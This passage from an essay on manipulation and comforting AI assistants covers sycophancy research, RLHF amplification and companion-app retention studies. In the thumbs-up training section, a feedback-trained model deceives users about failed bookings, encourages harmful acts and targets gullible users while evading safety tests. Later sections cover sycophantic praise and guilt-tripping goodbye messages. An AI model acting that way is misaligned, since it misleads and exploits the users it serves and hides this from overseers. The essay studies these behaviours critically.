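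This reply is incomplete. A nurse who patiently explains what the medicine does also aims to get her patient to take it, but we wouldn't say that she imposes that aim on him. The difference must lie in how each nurse gets her patient to take the medicine. So Renzo has to rely on the other part of his theory, that the flirting nurse gets her patient to do the right thing for the wrong reason. That seems a fair complaint against her, though not a serious one.

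The encyclopedia raises a further problem. There are several kinds of reasons, and we need to know which ones a manipulator interferes with. If the relevant reasons depend on what a person cares about, Mara is responding to hers perfectly well, because she wants to feel better and talking to the assistant makes her feel better. If there are reasons that don't depend on what she cares about, perhaps she ought to spend the time on something more worthwhile. But then we would have to show that she is missing something, and in the harmless version of her case it is hard to say what. Renzo's account gives grounds for condemning influence that makes people reason badly, even when it helps them, but few grounds for objecting to influence that leaves their reasoning sound.

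### What a mistake can explain

On Noggle's Mistake Account, manipulation is bad because it leads people into mistakes, and mistakes are bad. This explanation is attractive partly because it covers excessive guilt as well as false beliefs, so lies are not a special case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the worry that manipulation often feels like a violation, while an ordinary mistake doesn't. If you miss a train because you misread the timetable, you are annoyed with yourself. But if you misread it because a colleague made you too anxious to think clearly, so that he could get to the meeting first, you have a complaint against him, even though the mistake and its consequences may be the same.

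Noggle could answer that the same is true of injuries. A broken leg is equally bad whether you slipped or someone pushed you, but only the push wrongs you. Even so, part of the reason we shouldn't push people down the stairs is that broken legs are bad. Similarly, the badness of mistakes could explain why we shouldn't lead people into them, and the sense of violation could come from someone doing so on purpose.

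This answer works well when the mistake is serious, but it is less convincing when the mistake is harmless. Suppose your roommate always gets you to choose the film he wants by sounding disappointed whenever you suggest another. You like his films just as much, so your misplaced sympathy hardly matters. Yet you might be furious if you found out that he had been doing this on purpose for six years, and misplaced sympathy over a film is too minor a mistake to explain that grievance.

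The target may have a grievance even when they make no mistake. Breakey (2023) describes a discussion in which Anna gives Bob accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes is true, but deliberately withholds facts that she thinks would mislead him. Breakey argues that Anna is guilty of a rational kind of manipulation.

If Anna is right about the evidence, Bob ends up with a true belief, and she may have saved him from an error. On the Mistake Account, he therefore has little to complain about. But he thought they were looking at the question together, when she had decided in advance which facts he could handle. An adult can reasonably complain about that, though a ten-year-old whose teacher leaves the exceptions out of a grammar lesson cannot. Mara could reasonably make the same complaint if her assistant withheld something because it might upset her, even if knowing it would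 not have changed her conclusion.

In the harmless version of her case, though, she isn't missing any facts, her relief is fitting, and she doesn't act against her own judgment, so the Mistake Account implies that nothing is wrong. Its defenders may think this is correct.

### The breach of some other right

In 2023, Sophie Gibert argued that nothing about manipulation itself makes it wrong. She thinks that when manipulation wrongs someone, it does so by infringing some other right the person has against interference.

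Gibert's argument relies on cases in which one person makes another reason worse without seeming to wrong him. Parmer's unpublished reply to her, *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024), describes several. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties so that he will pay more for the ties. A lawyer chooses an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man. A basketball player taunts her opponent about playing it safe so that he takes bad risks. Gibert also thinks a negotiator may play to a man's ego but may not bring up something sensitive to make him too ashamed to negotiate well. Both tactics worsen his reasoning, so something else has to explain why only one of them wrongs him.

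Parmer answers that many of these tactics are more controversial than Gibert allows. Referees can penalize rugby players for faking an injury, for example, and some writers on negotiation think the parties should never mislead each other. Where such tactics are acceptable, he thinks conventions can explain why. Boxers have given up their claim not to be hit, so boxing doesn't show that it is normally fine to knock people out. People who enter a negotiation may similarly have given up their claim not to be manipulated while keeping their claim to privacy. The man with the embarrassing past can then object to the invasion of his privacy but not to the manipulation.

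The comparison with boxing works well for basketball but less well for the shop, because a customer who has never heard that the order of prices affects what he will pay hasn't knowingly entered a contest with the saleswoman. Either she wrongs him slightly or, as Gibert thinks, this sort of influence needs no excuse.

Gibert has more trouble with manipulation that does seem wrong. In one example, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert suggests that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds it ad hoc to give people this right while denying them a right not to be manipulated. He also thinks Gibert needs to explain why people so often complain of manipulation if manipulation is never what wrongs them.

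A right not to be misled wouldn't explain what is wrong with your grandmother's guilt trip, because she may not have misled you about anything. Gibert could say that your grandmother did nothing wrong, or look for another right. A right not to be made to feel guilty without good reason would cover the case, but it sounds very much like a right against one kind of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that Gibert needs rights that we have independent reason to believe in. It also notes that Renzo has criticized her view. On his own theory, Gibert leaves out the main wrong, because turning people's agency against them would be wrong even if it infringed none of their other rights.

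Still, Gibert's approach is useful when people can't agree on whether an influence is manipulation, because we can ask which rights it infringes without settling that first. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that manipulation is often the wrong charge against algorithms that select what people see online, because standard accounts require an intention or attitude that may be absent there. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, also begins with the moral wrong but still uses the word "manipulated", which he applies to behavior explained by an injustice.

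Patricia Greenspan's view could provide some of the rights that Gibert needs. She suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which vary from one relationship to another. Two strangers haggling over a used car don't owe each other much openness about their tactics, but a patient can expect his doctor not to exploit his wish to please her. We have reason to think these expectations are legitimate whatever we think about manipulation.

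We may not need a single explanation. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in all of it. He may be right, but a guilt trip could still be wrong because the guilt is excessive, and training someone to stay home could be wrong for a different reason, that she would have resisted it.

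On Gibert's view, the developer in the harmless version of Mara's case has done nothing wrong unless it infringed one of her rights, for example by studying her private conversations without permission to find out what soothes her. Greenspan could add that if the developer sold her the assistant as a companion that would put her interests first, it broke the terms of their relationship by putting return visits first, even though Mara has so far lost nothing by it. If the developer did neither of these things, Mara can still complain that it saw her loneliness mainly as a means of influencing her. That complaint is real, but much weaker than the one she would have if the assistant had made her lose her friends.

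## How tuning for user satisfaction produces comfort

Mara's developer only had to collect ratings and train its assistant to earn higher ones. It didn't have to write any comforting replies, or even decide that the assistant should be comforting. Training on ratings is standard for AI assistants, and it can turn a slight preference among raters into a very strong tendency in the system.

### From ratings to replies

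An assistant like Mara's runs on a language model, a program that gives each possible reply a probability and picks one accordingly. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of text and then adjust it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer.
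2. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every reply a score, or reward, and a bigger gap between two scores means that more people should prefer the higher-scoring reply.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce replies with a high predicted reward, but with a penalty for moving too far from how it replied before.

If the last step worked perfectly, it would give this result:

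new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model near its starting point, so the rewards matter more when β is small. Shapira and his coauthors use β for the inverse of this number, so in their version the rewards matter more when β is large. Real training only approximates the formula.

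### Two true replies

Suppose Mara writes that her oldest friend hasn't called for two weeks. A candid reply would be that Mara never returned the friend's last two calls, as she mentioned a few days ago. A comforting one would be that it hurts when someone you love goes quiet. Both are true. Imagine that these are the only possible replies, that the model starts out equally likely to give either, and that the reward model scores the candid reply at 0.60 and the comforting one at 0.75. I.e. the gap is 0.15, and the formula gives these probabilities:

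| β | Candid reply | Comforting reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 95% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how lopsided the outcome can be. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the most common kind, a gap of 0.15 means that people preferred the comforting reply only about 54% of the time. With β = 1, training would reproduce that preference exactly. With β = 0.05, the assistant gives the comforting reply 19 times out of 20, although nearly half of the raters preferred the other one. Nobody told the assistant to say anything false or needed to plan to make Mara feel better.

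The effect also depends on how often the model gave the comforting reply before training. If it did so 10% of the time, the same rewards would raise this to 33% with β = 0.1 and 69% with β = 0.05. If it almost never did, training would have few such replies to reinforce. Shapira and his coauthors point out that a model can't drift far when it is confident of a fact, whatever the user thinks. It could probably drift further in conversations like Mara's, where many different replies would be reasonable.

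A developer can get a similar effect without retraining the model, by having it write several replies and showing the user the one with the highest predicted reward. If the model wrote Mara four replies, she would see a comforting one about 94% of the time, because she would get a candid reply only if all four were candid.

### When ratings favor agreement

Comfort is not inevitable, since the same training would have made the assistant more candid if raters had slightly preferred the candid reply. More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes any feature of a reply more common exactly when that feature correlates positively with exp(reward/β) among the original model's replies. When training pressure is weak, the feature becomes more common if replies with it have a higher average reward than replies without it. Under strong pressure, a few replies with extremely high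 rewards can outweigh the average.

They then tested whether publicly available reward models favor replies that agree with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief or a challenge from the user, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

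The reward models scored truthful replies higher than agreeable ones more often than not, but they did the reverse often enough to matter. This experiment used false claims, so it didn't measure how often reward models score the comforting reply higher when both replies are true. Accuracy no longer counts against the comforting reply then, so this could well happen more often, but someone would have to measure it.

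Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and his coauthors conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. Mara is in this situation, since she rates replies to her own account of her life.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that people judge a reply right after reading it, when they can tell whether it was pleasant but not whether it helped. If a candid reply gets Mara to call her friend, the benefit may arrive weeks later, and the developer will probably never hear about it. Even if it did, it would struggle to work out which of ninety conversations had helped. A thumbs-up, by contrast, arrives at once and is clearly tied to one reply. *Position* also points out that companies have commercial reasons to want people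 to keep talking.

This argument is strongest when a pleasant reply isn't a helpful one, but often the same reply is both. Someone who can't sleep at three in the morning may need soothing more than advice, and in that case her immediate rating is a good guide to what helped.

### Agreement, praise and emotional validation

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or affirms users more than the facts or their interests support. The word covers several behaviors. Suppose Mara shows her assistant an angry email that she has drafted to her ex-husband and says, wrongly, that a court could never see it. The assistant might do any of these:

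- It might agree with the false claim and tell her that emails can't be used as evidence.
- It might praise her by calling the email powerful and beautifully written.
- It might validate her feelings by saying that it makes sense to be angry after the year she has had.

Only the false agreement has to contain a factual error. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, draw a similar distinction between sycophancy about information, about a user's judgments and about feelings. They note that flattery can be accurate but leave out faults. They attribute sycophancy in AI systems to training and design rather than to an aim to win favor.

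The evidence that agreement and praise are distinct comes from inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied three behaviors: agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. For each behavior, they averaged the numbers over examples with it and over examples without it, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with that behavior.

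In the early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, but they separated in later layers. The direction for praise was different from both throughout. When the researchers added one of these directions to the model's internal activations as it wrote, they could make that behavior more common while barely affecting the other two. The result held in three models.

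This is good evidence that a developer could stop its assistant from endorsing false claims without changing how much it flatters users. But the main tests used simple arithmetic and facts, not emotional validation, so we don't know whether emotional validation could be separated from praise as cleanly.

Agreement with false claims is the easiest of the three to measure, because someone knows the right answer. Researchers typically add a wrong guess to a question, or reply to a correct answer with "Are you sure?", and count how often the model adopts the guess or drops its answer. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify these two methods and three others: giving the model a description of the user, planting misleading words or images, and asking another language model to judge. They warn that a model which drops a correct answer when challenged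 may just be unreliable, and that adapting to a user's description may be ordinary personalization. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people found the replies sycophantic.

Praise is harder to measure because it depends on what the person deserves. "Great job!" suits a five-year-old who has solved a sum better than it suits an engineer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, therefore calculate the excess:

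excess praise = praise given − praise warranted, or zero if this is negative

The first number is the sum of a language model's ratings of how strong the praise is in each sentence. The second depends on how good the user's contribution was compared with what one would expect from that user. This calculation matched human judgments much better than asking a language model whether the praise was excessive. But people don't entirely agree on which replies praise too much. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with each other, and somewhat less with the researchers.

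Emotional validation involves neither a correct answer nor a contribution to grade, so one way to assess it is to compare models with people. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues that counted validation among five ways of protecting a user's self-image. Language models did all five substantially more than human respondents did when answering open-ended questions and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. But people on Reddit can be harsh, so doing more of this than they do isn't necessarily excessive.

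Across three studies, Rehani and colleagues had 877 participants read conversations with a chatbot and rate how it behaved. The ratings formed three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement about the conversation. None of these is quite emotional validation. Sycophancy ratings were consistently linked to empathy ratings, which makes it hard to train a chatbot to be empathetic but not sycophantic using people's impressions alone.

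Everything Mara's assistant tells her is true, so it would pass any test that only checks whether it agrees with false claims. Such a test can't show whether her relief fits her situation.

### Training on a thumbs-up

Much of the feedback in RLHF comes from people paid to compare replies. Users' own ratings are cheaper and more directly reflect what a company's customers like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if a developer trained a model on these ratings.

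They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations, and repeated the process. Harmful behavior appeared after a few rounds:

- When users said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and rewarded support, the model started encouraging them.
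- When a booking failed without the user seeing it, the model often claimed that it had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking, the model left out the drawbacks. The simulation made users happier afterwards if they went ahead.
- When users asked political questions, the model agreed with their views, however extreme.

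The booking example is plain deception. Leaving out drawbacks might also be deception, depending on what the user concludes. Encouraging someone who already wants to take drugs doesn't require a false belief. The training rewarded any response that earned a thumbs-up, whether or not it deceived anyone.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers also had only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the trained model gave them harmful encouragement and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who read a hundred random conversations would expect to find about two bad ones. Rudinow would have said that a person who picked out gullible users this way was playing on a supposed weakness.

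Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training did little to change the behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but the trained model sometimes manipulated users in subtler ways. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed nothing unusual.

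This experiment shows that such targeting is possible, but not that it is common. The users were simulated, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones were written to imply that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users rarely give such clear clues in one message, though someone who talks to an assistant every night for three months may give many. The model was also small and is now old. But about five months after the paper came out, a company added thumbs-up data to the training of a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

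### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, the company had relied too much on short-term feedback, and the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), describes a model that not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

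OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.70 and a comforting reply 0.60, while the thumbs-up signal scores them 0.50 and 0.90. If the main signal makes up 90% of the combined score, the candid reply scores higher, 0.68 to 0.63. If it makes up 70%, the comforting reply scores higher, 0.69 to 0.64. With β = 0.1 and both replies equally likely at the start, this change in weighting would raise the share of comforting replies from 38% to 62%, even though each signal's own scores stay the same.

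OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user test was poorly suited to finding this problem, because a model that has become too eager to please will tend to look better on a test that measures whether users are pleased. The expert testers' vague unease turned out to be better evidence.

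This episode is limited evidence because it rests on OpenAI's own accounts of its mistake, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and newer data, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Still, OpenAI had little to gain by blaming user feedback if it wasn't involved, and the explanation fits what we would expect from the formula.

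### Training for warmth

A developer can also make an assistant comforting on purpose, without using ratings, by training it on examples of warm replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with five models, including GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. Then they trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies.

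The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

Other explanations don't account for this well. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length hardly changed the result. They did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which got worse on the knowledge test. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies, accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. Telling a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

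These results complicate the example of the two true replies. A developer may want an assistant that is both comforting and truthful, but training for warmth can make it less truthful, especially with people who are sad. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn this from human writing, where people often soften the truth to be kind. A developer that tunes for comfort therefore has more reason than usual to check that its assistant is still truthful.

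But it doesn't follow that comfort always depends on falsehood. The warm models still answered many questions correctly. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. Their main tests also used questions with clear answers, and it is harder to say what counts as an error when someone asks whether her friend still cares about her.

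### Have developers reduced it?

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release, even when users liked the model. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help when users come to regret a reply. That would help less with Mara, who might be as satisfied after three months as she was on the first night.

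Measurements of newer models show that the problem hasn't gone away. In their 2026 study of praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in these shares of replies:

| Model | All replies | Replies about moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 67.7% |

On chemistry questions, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 0.3%. The models overpraised people much more often in conversations where nobody could look up the answer, and those conversations are the most like Mara's.

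The differences between the models suggest that developers' choices matter. But the table compares models from different companies, not successive versions of the same model, so it doesn't show how much any company has improved. It also covers only praise. Praise and false agreement can change separately, so a company that reported less false agreement might still have an assistant that flatters people or soothes them too much.

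One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward. In the example of the two true replies, taking 0.15 off the comforting reply would bring the chances back to 50–50. Shapira and colleagues show that a penalty just large enough to stop agreement with false claims from increasing changes the trained model as little as possible. This penalty requires a program that can reliably detect such agreement, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied. Penalizing excessive comfort would be harder still, because the program would have to distinguish it from comfort that someone needed.

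Companies also face pressure in the other direction. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT affirmed them too much and complained again when it became cold. They suggest that companies offer an optional mode, trained and tested for users' long-term well-being, in which people could ask the assistant to coach and challenge them. Mara could then decide how much candor she wanted, though she might well switch the mode off on a bad night.

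## What studies of comforting systems have found

Training on ratings can make an assistant more comforting, but that doesn't show that comfort changes what users believe, feel or do. Researchers have tested this in several experiments since 2025, with mixed results. The findings are hard to apply to someone like Mara because almost every study varied something besides comfort, such as whether the system took the user's side or claimed to have feelings.

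### Messages that delay a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, especially after a long conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply to these goodbyes. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion, and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each of six apps.

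On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. Many were complaints that she was leaving too soon, and others were hints about something she would miss. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, never used these tactics, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

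The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye to it. Each person got one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
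| Says it needs her and begs her to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that she is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "Grabs" her arm and says she isn't going | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says it wants to tell her one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The effects on time were between about 0.4 and 1.0 standard deviations, which is moderate to large for a single sentence.

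Afterwards, people rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when the reply appeared, and how much they had wanted to continue for fun. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Guilt and enjoyment didn't help explain people's behavior. The only comforting reply was the good wish, and people who got it left soonest, so the experiment isn't evidence that comfort keeps people talking.

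People gave these ratings after they had finished chatting, so what they had just done could have affected their memory. But the conversations showed a similar pattern. The researchers read 250 in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. Everyone who had been offered "one more thing" showed curiosity about it, while a third of those whose arm the chatbot had "grabbed" objected, and one asked whether it was threatening her.

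The conversations also suggest politeness as a motive, which the ratings didn't cover. About 43% of these people answered politely, and three quarters said again that they were leaving. One kept reassuring a chatbot that said it was afraid of being alone. Some people seem to have stayed after deciding to go because they didn't want to be rude, as they might with a clingy acquaintance.

The arm-grabbing reply is the better counterexample to the view that manipulation requires deception. People are unlikely to have thought a chatbot was holding their arm, yet those who got this reply stayed about four times as long as those who got the good wish. The most effective reply is a weaker counterexample because it may well have been deceptive. It implied that the chatbot had something particular to say, when it may only have made something up once the person asked.

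In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't need much of a relationship. The researchers then asked 1,137 people to imagine getting one of the replies. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 74 after the arm-grabbing, 70 after the begging, 46 after a neutral goodbye, and 43 after the "one more thing" reply. People therefore hardly resented the message that held them longest, although they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral one.

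None of these experiments followed anyone beyond a single conversation, so they can't show that the replies create a habit. Some of the replies might even prevent one by driving people away.

### Being told that you were right

A chatbot can comfort people by taking their side in a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often this happens. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts by people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

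They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of these disputes and read an AI reply telling them they were in the right or in the wrong. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat each participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

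In the first experiment, people who got the agreeable reply rated themselves about 2.0 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who got the critical one. They were also about 1.5 points less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. In the second experiment, which used people's own conflicts, the differences were smaller, about 1.0 and 0.5 points. In both experiments, people rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions about 13% higher.

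The main weakness is that the second experiment had no neutral chatbot. It compared a chatbot that agreed with people to one instructed to find their conduct morally unacceptable. If ordinary advice would have left someone at 4 on the scale, a one-point gap could mean that agreement raised her to 5, that criticism lowered her to 3, or a bit of each. The difference in people's wish to return is also hard to interpret, since they may simply not want to go back to a chatbot that scolds them.

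This study is mainly evidence about belief, but it doesn't show that the beliefs were false. In the first experiment, the beliefs contradicted the Reddit verdict, but that verdict may have been wrong. In the second, the researchers looked for ambiguous conflicts, so nobody knows how many participants had behaved badly. A woman who has felt terrible for a year about leaving someone off a guest list may see it more accurately after hearing that it was reasonable.

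In the first experiment, the researchers also varied the tone, so that some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine. The friendly tone didn't affect how right people thought they were, which suggests that the verdict rather than the warmth changed their minds. This gives some support to philosophers who think beliefs matter most, but the support is limited because a few friendly phrases in one message are a poor test of the effect of three months of kindness.

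In the second experiment, the agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a possible reason people became less willing to make up. The omission resembles the comforting reply about Mara's friend, which was true but left out the calls she hadn't returned. On Noggle's theory, this would be a fault in what someone attends to, which wouldn't require a false sentence.

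People also called the agreeable chatbot fair or objective about as often as they did the critical one. Many of them therefore probably didn't notice the slant, as the hidden-influence view requires.

All of this concerns what people said they intended after one conversation. The researchers didn't check whether anyone apologized, or whether anyone came back.

### Four weeks with a warmer model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created five versions of the model, from cold and formal to extremely warm and eager for a relationship, by adding a direction to its internal activations or subtracting it. They randomly assigned each person to one version and to discussing either personal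 matters or British politics. They also gave some of the models a memory of earlier conversations.

This table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on 100-point scales:

| What people reported | Warm minus cold | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from about 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no clear difference | The gap stayed about the same |
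| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell with all versions, faster with warm ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose with all versions, faster with warm ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

The first row supports the complaint that immediate ratings mislead developers. Developers who relied on ratings from one conversation would have overestimated how much more engaging people would find the warm models a month later.

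Kirk and colleagues interpret the other results using a distinction from addiction research between wanting and liking. People usually want what they like, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he hardly enjoys anymore. The researchers measured wanting by how sad participants felt at the end of conversations. By this measure, 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. Compared with cold models, warm models produced this pattern in about one additional person for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when people also discussed personal matters.

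If this is right, it looks like the beginning of a habit, similar to that of a rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants. But sadness is a weak measure of wanting. People are often sad at the end of a holiday that they wouldn't choose to extend. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. The study also required participants to talk to it every weekday, so we can't tell whether they would have opened it without being asked.

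One behavioral measure was whether participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end, and 44% did. In a second trial, 1,506 people who had a single conversation and returned a month later were only about half as likely to say goodbye. This is consistent with growing attachment. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the trials, and the experiments on companion apps suggest that some people say a polite goodbye to any chatbot they have been talking to.

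Calling this an addiction would go too far. Stronger doses of an addictive drug usually make dependence worse, but people liked the warmest model less than a moderately warm one and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues note this difference and think a better comparison is an activity that does little direct harm but takes time from better ones. They studied the general population, so their averages could hide much worse effects on a few vulnerable people.

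The warmth had no detectable effect on well-being. At the end of the month, people who had used warm models had the same emotional health, on average, as those who had used cold ones, and nearly the same social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others. The results suggest that a difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction is unlikely. Warm models left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect faded over the month.

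The topic of conversation mattered a little more. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the personal group did about as well as people who had only one conversation, and the politics group did better. So the personal conversations may have lacked a benefit that the political ones had, rather than done harm, though this again compares people across the two trials.

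The trial has a more basic limitation for the question of deception. Besides being kind, the warm models expressed simulated emotions and sometimes claimed to have lived through things. After four weeks, their users rated the model 14.5 points closer to a friend on a scale from tool to friend, and were somewhat more inclined, by 4.9 points, to think that AI systems really are conscious. Any of these changes might have contributed to the attachment. The trial therefore doesn't show what would have happened if the models had been equally kind but had never pretended to have a life.

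### Young adults in love with a chatbot

Long relationships are hard to create in an experiment, so some researchers have interviewed people who already have one. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats.

Most participants thought the relationship had been good for them overall. They said they felt less anxious and more confident, and several said they had learned how to talk about their feelings. One woman, encouraged by her companion's pep talks when she started college, made friends whom she thinks she might otherwise have been too awkward to approach. Another began taking her medication more regularly. A man who stopped both his medication and his therapy also considered that a success, though his doctor might have disagreed.

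Some of the same people described something like a bad habit. One called the relationship an addiction, another skipped classes to chat, and a third had to put her phone in a drawer to study. Seven had broken up with their companion at some point, and five of them went back.

Returning doesn't show that they were acting out of habit rather than for a reason. One man went back after about a year because he was lonely. Others stopped easily when their reason went away, as people do when they are pursuing a goal. A man who had used his companion to cope with exams lost interest once they were over, and a woman who had started after a breakup deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. The woman with the phone in the drawer is harder to classify. She remembered that her companion always had something good to say, so she may have been giving in to a temptation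 she still enjoyed.

These interviews also contain the best evidence so far on whether people endorse such a relationship. One woman was trying to pull away from her companion and felt guilty that she couldn't. She is in the position of Frankfurt's unwilling smoker. The man with the exams wished it had never happened. But another woman said that she now turned to her companion first for support and was less interested in talking to her boyfriend. She didn't think this was a big problem, so on Frankfurt's theory her desire is her own.

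One participant wondered whether her companion liked her or was just programmed to act as if he did, and for a while she barely talked to him. She soon went back because she had nobody else to share things with, and she compared being without him to drug withdrawal. It isn't clear whether she had decided that where his affection came from didn't matter or had found that she couldn't act on her doubts.

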